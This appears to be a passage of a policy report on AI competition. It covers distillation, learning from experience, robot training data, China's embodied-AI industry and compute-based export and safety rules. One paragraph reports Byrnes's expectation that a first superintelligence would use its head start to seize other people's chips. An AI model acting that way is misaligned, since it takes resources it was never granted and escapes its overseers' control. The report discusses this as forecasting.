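A model's skills are easy to copy through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained on R1's answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion weights and 49.1% with 7 billion. Around 4 billion tokens of answers are enough for this kind of distillation. Epoch AI says MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of training on Claude's outputs,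 may have collected 100 billion tokens.

But distillation probably doesn't save enough compute to be the whole explanation. Epoch AI tentatively guesses, from patchy evidence, that it cuts the compute needed for broad skills several-fold, but less than tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese lab, combined. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could get everything they needed from Claude's answers.

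The other half of Patel's explanation, that technique is hard to copy, is weaker. DeepSeek took only four months to produce a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model. A small academic team, working from limited public information, came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

Patel and Han's experiment supports the view that data drives progress, but they compared only public recipes and texts. Their results can't show whether recipes or texts leak faster from a lab that keeps both secret.

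If distillation were the main explanation, open models should be further behind in areas where labs restrict access. Labs do limit what their models will do for hackers, and the cybersecurity gap is unusually large. But the gap in furniture assembly is just as large, and labs have no reason to restrict that.

Epoch AI suggests a simpler explanation, that the gap has stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute hasn't changed much either. All three explanations could be partly true. Their relative importance would matter if the leading labs kept their best models private, because distillation would stop but rivals could still hire researchers, guess at methods and buy chips.

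### If systems learn from experience in software

Learning from experience takes a lot of compute because the system has to generate its own data. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that labs were now spending more compute on RL than on pretraining, though his only source was posts on Twitter. He also said that anything a lab can do with a value function, it can do without one, "just more slowly". A lab with enough chips can therefore use a cruder method.

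That is a problem for a company like Ineffable Intelligence. If an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour, the company's whole $1.1 billion would rent about 63,000 of them for a year, less than 4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Ineffable therefore needs a more efficient method than today's RL or much more money. But the frontier labs would lose some of their advantage if they had to rebuild their systems. NVIDIA says that learning from experience that doesn't resemble human language may require new model designs and training algorithms.

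When a simulator is public, nobody can own the data. After DeepMind described AlphaZero, volunteers pooled their home computers to train Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program, in the same way. It beat Stockfish in a major computer championship in 2019. The volunteers didn't need DeepMind's 44 million games because their program could play its own. A private simulator of something more useful, such as a chemical plant or a hospital, would be a much better asset, and the companies that run plants and hospitals are well placed to build one.

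For tasks that nobody can simulate, an AI has to learn from real users. Suppose 1% of OpenAI's billion or so users told ChatGPT once a week whether its advice had worked. OpenAI would get 10 million results a week, while a start-up with 100,000 users would get 1,000. If the AI needs many attempts at each task, as today's models do, the start-up has almost no chance of competing.

But companies don't always have the right to learn from their users. OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers that they won't train on their data by default, and business tasks often have the most measurable results. Cursor, the code editor, is much smaller than either but already trains a model on its users' reactions. A company that does one kind of work, and whose customers agree to share the results, could beat a general chatbot at that work, but would find it much harder to catch up in general ability.

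### If systems need a body

No company publishes a full list of its robots and recordings, so this comparison is rough.

| Developer | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Robot models, a frontier language model, YouTube's video, humanoid makers as partners, and a sister company, Waymo, that runs driverless taxis | A large fleet of its own robots with hands |
| Tesla | Millions of cars with cameras, its own factories, and a humanoid, Optimus | A frontier language model of its own |
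| Nvidia | Chips, robot simulators, and robot models for other companies to build on | Robots at work, since its customers own them |
| Robot start-ups | Recordings made for training, such as Generalist's half a million hours | Compute, and large language models of their own |
| OpenAI | Money, compute, and stakes in robot start-ups | Published results from robots in recent years |
| Anthropic | Money and compute | Any known robot controller or large store of robot data |

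Google looks strongest because it has something in nearly every category. Physical Intelligence built its espresso-making controller on a Google model, and V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from videos on Google's YouTube. Tesla has more cameras on the road than anyone, but driving footage shows little about how to use hands. OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2021, citing a shortage of data, and later started another. Nvidia could do well whoever wins, since most of the others buy its chips.

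Anthropic's position is better than it looks in the table if recordings of people are enough, as they were for Generalist's pretraining. At $30 per recorded hour for wages and equipment, a made-up but plausible price, Generalist's half a million hours would cost $15 million, and a billion hours $30 billion, less than a quarter of the cash Anthropic had in October. Recording a billion hours would also take half a million people working full-time for a year, so a lab couldn't do it quickly or in secret.

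If robots have to learn from their own actions, as Paolo and colleagues argue, money is less useful because someone has to build and run the robots. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 5,000 hours a year would produce 50 million hours of experience. Tesla could put such a fleet in its own factories. Most start-ups would have to persuade customers to take their robots, and China's humanoid makers might deploy theirs first.

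Rights to the recordings could matter as much as the robots. A car manufacturer that buys a robot may not want the robot's maker to keep video of the assembly line, let alone use it to train a model for a competitor. The maker might have to offer a discount or promise to use the movement data but not the images. A company that makes robots and uses them in its own factories avoids this problem.

A lead in embodied learning would probably last longer than one in language models, because distillation would be slow. If a text model writes 100 tokens a second and a rival runs 1,000 conversations at once, the rival can collect 4 billion tokens in 11 hours. Robots have to move in real time, so ten of them running day and night would need nearly six years to produce half a million hours of data. A rival might need far fewer hours to copy a controller than Generalist needed to train one, but it would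 first have to obtain the robots.

### If someone finds a much better algorithm

How much a data-efficient algorithm benefits its discoverer depends on how large a gain it brings and how long it stays secret. Byrnes expects a very large gain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same step takes millions of person-years. If Byrnes is right, a company the size of Safe Superintelligence, with about 33 employees, could do it in under a year.

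Money, users and large data centres would matter little in that case. If training needs only about one gaming graphics card, developers wouldn't need revenue to buy more chips, so Byrnes thinks they probably wouldn't release a product before they had superintelligence. He also expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once they knew how, so a small team's only advantage would be that others didn't know its method.

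Epoch AI's essay on compute suggests that if two labs get the same benefit from the same trick, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Byrnes's own list of ways to go beyond human intelligence includes adding neurons, running faster and making copies, all of which use more chips. If a human-level system needs only one gaming card, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run well over a million copies, while a start-up with 100 chips could run about 100.

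A tenfold gain in efficiency shows how this might work. Suppose the new method reaches any given skill with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the compute. To match a rival that doesn't have it, a lab needs:

compute needed = rival's research compute ÷ efficiency gain

OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and the rest to serve users. If the same share applied at the end of the year, it had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. A start-up with no customers could match that with 87,000 if its methods were ten times as compute-efficient. At $2 an hour each, renting them would cost about $1.5 billion a year, which Safe Superintelligence can probably afford.

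Now suppose a start-up with 150,000 H100-equivalents finds the method, and it leaks after six months.

| | Start-up's effective compute | OpenAI's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 150,000 | 870,000 |
| While the method is secret | 1.5 million | 870,000 |
| After the leak | 1.5 million | 8.7 million |

If each company needs three months to train a new model, the start-up's model appears in month three and OpenAI's in month nine. The start-up leads for about six months, after which OpenAI has 5.8 times as much effective compute as the start-up, the same ratio as before the discovery. If OpenAI had found the method first, it would have had 58 times as much until the method leaked.

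A six-month lead could still be very valuable. The start-up could raise money, sign up customers or sell itself for a huge price. If its model is also good at AI research, it might find another improvement before the first one leaks. Byrnes expects a more extreme outcome, in which the first superintelligence uses its head start to get hold of other people's chips. With a thousandfold gain, the start-up would need only 870 chips to match OpenAI's research compute, and it might finish before anyone else had heard of the method.

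The evidence so far fits the smaller gain better. The best public methods could improve data efficiency five- to tenfold, but they use extra compute to do it, which favours the labs with the most chips. Byrnes could still be right, but only if someone finds an algorithm very different from anything researchers have published.

Distillation wouldn't reveal this kind of secret. Rivals could train on the new system's answers and copy many of its skills, but the answers wouldn't show how the system had learned them. The copy would still need thousands of examples to learn the next skill, while the original might need ten. The discoverer could keep its lead in jobs that change every day or differ from one company to the next, at least until one of its researchers took the idea to another lab.

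## China's investment in embodied AI and the national lead

If AI had to learn through a body, the ranking of countries could change more than the ranking of companies. A lab that needs robots can order them, buy a start-up or invest in several, but a country can't buy a network of factories and parts suppliers that took decades to grow. American developers would all face the same shortage of nearby suppliers and of factories willing to take robots, so it wouldn't change their ranking much. China has less of that problem. Its factories installed more industrial robots in five years than those of all other countries combined, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China.

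The United States made location matter more in July 2026, when it banned imports of advanced foreign-made robots. An American lab that wants thousands of cheap humanoids to collect data may no longer be able to order them from Hangzhou. Ding (2026) calls the ban counterproductive in *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector*.

### What Beijing means by embodied AI

In both China and the West, "embodied AI" usually means hardware that senses its surroundings, makes its own decisions, acts, and learns from what happens, according to *Embodied AI*, a paper by Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment. A drone or a self-driving car can qualify, but a humanoid that only waves at visitors doesn't. *China's Embodied AI*, a study by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that some Chinese definitions also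 include agents in simulated worlds. It also describes an official guide from 2024 that grades embodied systems in stages, the last of which is artificial general intelligence.

According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the Chinese industry ministry's draft standards of August 2026 define humanoid robots as AI-driven machines with human-like forms that can perform complex tasks autonomously. Many humanoids on sale today would not meet that definition, because people steer them or program their routines in advance.

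### Plans and money

Embodied AI first appeared in the Chinese premier's annual work report in March 2025, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes it a priority industry. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer identify five aims: faster growth, replacements for a shrinking workforce, a stronger military, foreign customers who depend on Chinese robots, and general AI. The central government lets provinces try different approaches and then copies what works. The city of Beijing concentrates on chips, Shanghai on components, and Guangdong and Zhejiang on complete robots.

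| Fund | Size | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National venture fund and three regional funds | 1 trillion yuan (about $143 billion) | 20 years | Robotics and other new technologies |
| City of Beijing | 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) | 15 years | AI and robotics |
| City of Shanghai | 560 million yuan ($77 million) at first closing | Not stated | Embodied AI |

These sums are smaller than they look. The largest is about $7 billion a year, spread across several technologies, while OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. But the Chinese state also subsidizes some automation projects and creates customers.

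In June 2026 China's industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies began a national campaign to put robots to work. Local governments and state firms must test and deploy them this year, according to *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026). Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026) reported that the campaign aims to build the capacity to deploy robots by the ten thousand and to find more than 100 high-value uses for them by the end of 2026. By October the ministry had counted over 300 priority settings for tests and deployment, including warehouses, restaurants and homes.

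### The people who train the robots

*China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (Reuters, 2026) describes a training centre in the southern city of Liuzhou with more than 100 humanoids and a dozen trainers. Each trainer wears a headset that shows the robot's view and holds controllers that make the robot copy the trainer's arm movements. The trainers guide the robots through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice may get one in 300. If each attempt took 30 seconds, one usable movement would take the experienced trainer 25 minutes and the novice two and a half hours.

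A larger centre in Beijing covers 10,000 square metres and has 16 full-size copies of real settings, such as factories and homes (Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025)). Its trainers change the lighting, put obstacles in front of a cup or swap what's in it. China Daily (2026) reported that they also keep recordings of the robot dropping the cup, so that a model can learn what failure looks like.

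It isn't clear whether anyone will buy this data. The Liuzhou centre hopes to sell its recordings to factories, but three of its staff told Reuters that it depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, thinks this way of collecting data is inherently slow, even with hundreds of workers.

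The market-research firm IDC, in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), put China's total training data at tens of thousands of hours. That total probably leaves out some private data, since Xiaomi alone reports over 100,000 hours. The American start-up Generalist used over half a million hours to train GEN-1, so China may have the most training centres without having the most training data.

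### Do Chinese scientists think language models are a dead end?

Many senior Chinese scientists say general AI will come through embodiment, and Hannas and colleagues quote about a dozen of them. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University argues that human intelligence depends on learning from the physical environment as well as on thought. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call the lack of physical interaction a "bottleneck on the path to AGI". Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has said embodied intelligence is the only way for AI to keep developing.

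In theory, an embodied system should be less likely to invent facts, because sensory feedback would correct its errors. It could pick up social skills by working with people, and it would never run out of data. A fleet of robots could also share what each one learned.

These are predictions, and Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment won't automatically lead to general AI. Their complaint that language models have limited reasoning ability predates the mathematical proofs of 2026.

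Part of the disagreement is over how to define general AI. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin, two of the researchers in the study, suggest that the definition could include embodiment. Under that definition, a system that solved every open problem in mathematics but couldn't load a dishwasher would not be general AI, however useful it was.

Most of these scientists also want to give a language model a body rather than replace the model, which would add to the present paradigm. The neuroscientist Pu Muming says the language model can serve as the robot's brain. Andrew Yao, who won a Turing Award, called embodied general AI "the next step of large language models".

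Chinese companies are pursuing both language models and embodied AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba build some of the world's best open language models. The team of humanoids that UBTech put to work in a Zeekr car factory in 2025 ran on a reasoning model based on DeepSeek's R1. The government still treats language models as an important complement to embodied AI. If the embodiment view turns out to be wrong, China will still have language-model developers a few months behind the American leaders.

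### How many robots, and what they do

Market research firms differ on how many humanoid robots have been shipped. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives IDC's count for the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a different one, and GDN Online reports a third from Smart Analytics Global.

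| Research firm | Humanoids shipped worldwide, January to June 2026 | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 77.9% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | At least 86% |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Over 97% |

Counterpoint's 86% is the combined share of the top five makers, all Chinese. IDC put Chinese makers' share at 95% for 2025, so its lower figure for 2026 may reflect where the robots were sold rather than who made them. Agibot and Unitree dominate the market. By Counterpoint's count, Agibot shipped about 9,700 humanoids and Unitree more than 7,000.

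The official figures are higher. A ministry official said China had produced more than 40,000 humanoids by the end of June and would produce over 100,000 this year, according to *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026). The 40,000 is probably a running total, since MERICS puts Chinese output for the whole of 2025 at 12,800. As for the 100,000, Counterpoint Research expects worldwide shipments of just over 50,000, so either the ministry counts more kinds of robot or makers will build many that they don't ship.

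Few of these robots do ordinary work. Over 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count went to entertainment, research or data collection, and another 19% to serving and guiding customers. Factories received 13% and warehouses 5%, about 4,000 robots combined. For comparison, China makes about 556,000 conventional industrial robots a year.

### Robots bought to train robots

Much of the research demand comes from training centres like the one in Liuzhou. According to Ding's summary of an investigation by the Chinese outlet LatePost, state-owned companies buy shares in robot makers, set up data-collection centres with them, and then buy their robots for the centres. In one maker's prospectus, four of the top five customers were local governments or firms with state ties.

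Some centres have found no buyers for their data. One bought 80 million yuan worth of robots and resold some to schools. Unitree earned over 70% of its 2025 revenue from research uses and less than 10% from industry, and half of the industrial revenue was for corporate tours. The co-head of another company joked that any maker can sell 500 robots to competitors who each want one to study.

Rental prices for humanoid robots have fallen sharply. A state research institute reported in October that hiring one for a show cost about 20,000 yuan a day in early 2025 and a few thousand or less in 2026. Many of the robots work fewer than ten days a month, according to ifeng's *“不想打工”的人形机器人，在仓库里吃灰* (2026). Unitree's average price per humanoid also fell, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025, though the drop partly reflects better manufacturing.

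Would a factory buy one at that price? MERICS cites a Chinese brokerage that sets the break-even price at two years of a worker's pay:

2 × 80,000 yuan = 160,000 yuan

This assumes the robot replaces a whole worker. UBTech said in January that its newest model was at most half as efficient as a person, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. A robot that does half the work is worth 80,000 yuan on the same terms, or 160,000 if it works two shifts. Industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, so they need to become both cheaper and better. LatePost's reporters watched one of these humanoids take 70 seconds to move a bearing from a tray to a bin.

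China has more than 200 humanoid robot makers, by one investor's count, and many of them sell similar machines. Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026) reported that at least 29 Chinese robotics companies had closed since the start of 2025. The head of a Chinese research firm expects the first big shakeout in 2027 (Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* (2026)).

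The investment could still succeed. China's electric-car industry also had too many firms, wasteful local subsidies and years of overproduction, and it now leads the world. But electric cars already did what buyers wanted, and Chinese companies mainly had to make them cheaper. Humanoids still need better AI, which cheap manufacturing doesn't provide.

### Who supplies the parts and the software

MERICS reports that 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts are in China. The country's electric-car industry already makes the batteries, cameras and laser sensors that humanoids need, and China dominates the supply of rare earths used in robot motor magnets. Unitree's G1 costs about €11,650, compared with an estimated €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus, although the G1 is smaller.

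Some of the most precise robot parts come from outside China. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for exact positioning. Chinese makers also import most of their high-precision force sensors. One Chinese ranking of key components gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C.

The same ranking gives the United States an A for computing and for robot hands. American companies also lead in software. Google DeepMind invented the vision-language-action model, and the strongest published results with large amounts of physical data come from American start-ups. The Chinese companies Unitree, UBTech, Agibot and Galbot all use Nvidia's robot computers. *China can build humanoids at scale* (Chan, 2026) similarly puts the United States ahead by some measures in robot brains, and China ahead in mass production and gathering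 training data.

If embodied learning became decisive tomorrow, neither China nor the United States would have everything it needed. China could probably learn American methods, many of which are public, more easily than the United States could rebuild a supply chain. That favours China over five or ten years, if methods keep spreading as quickly as reasoning models did.

### What happens to policies built on compute

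The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Safety laws also use compute to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. These policies work best when the most capable systems also take the most compute to train.

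A robot controller can be well below both thresholds. Suppose a company trains one with 7 billion weights on half a million hours of recordings, and each second of recording becomes 500 tokens, which is a guess. That makes 900 billion tokens, and training takes:

6 × 7 billion weights × 900 billion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²² operations

About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete this training run in eleven days at 40% of full speed. Export controls can't do much to stop a project that small. The run would also need about 260 times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold, and it would still fall short if the compute used to pretrain a small language model as its base were counted.

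A much better algorithm would cause the same problem. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system would take about 2 × 10²² operations, which is even lower. Even a tenfold saving would cut the training compute for a model like Grok 4 from an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to half of California's threshold. Chip controls would still limit how many copies of the system a country could run, but they wouldn't stop the country from getting the system.

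But robot models may not stay small. Generalist's smallest model soon stopped benefiting from more data, and Nvidia's video-predicting DreamZero has twice as many weights as the controller in the example. Training a model with 100 billion weights on a billion hours of data would take about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. That is over twice the estimate for Grok 4 and well above both thresholds.

Unitree trains its robots' complex movements in Nvidia's simulation software, and Galbot uses it to generate examples of hands grasping objects. Simulation can partly make up for a country's shortage of real recordings, but only if the country has enough compute. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer count limited access to advanced chips, for both training and running models, among China's main weaknesses in embodied AI. So if AI shifted toward embodied learning, export controls would probably matter less at first, and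 then more as the models grew.

Washington could also restrict the chips inside the robots, and Chinese robot makers would struggle to replace them quickly. MERICS explains that the US has mostly not restricted these chips because they have little memory bandwidth and can't link to other chips, which makes them poor for training large models. China could respond by cutting off magnets for robot motors. It already restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025.

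Safety regulators could replace compute thresholds with tests of what a system can do, or with limits on how many robots it controls. Such rules would cover a capable model trained with little compute. But nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.
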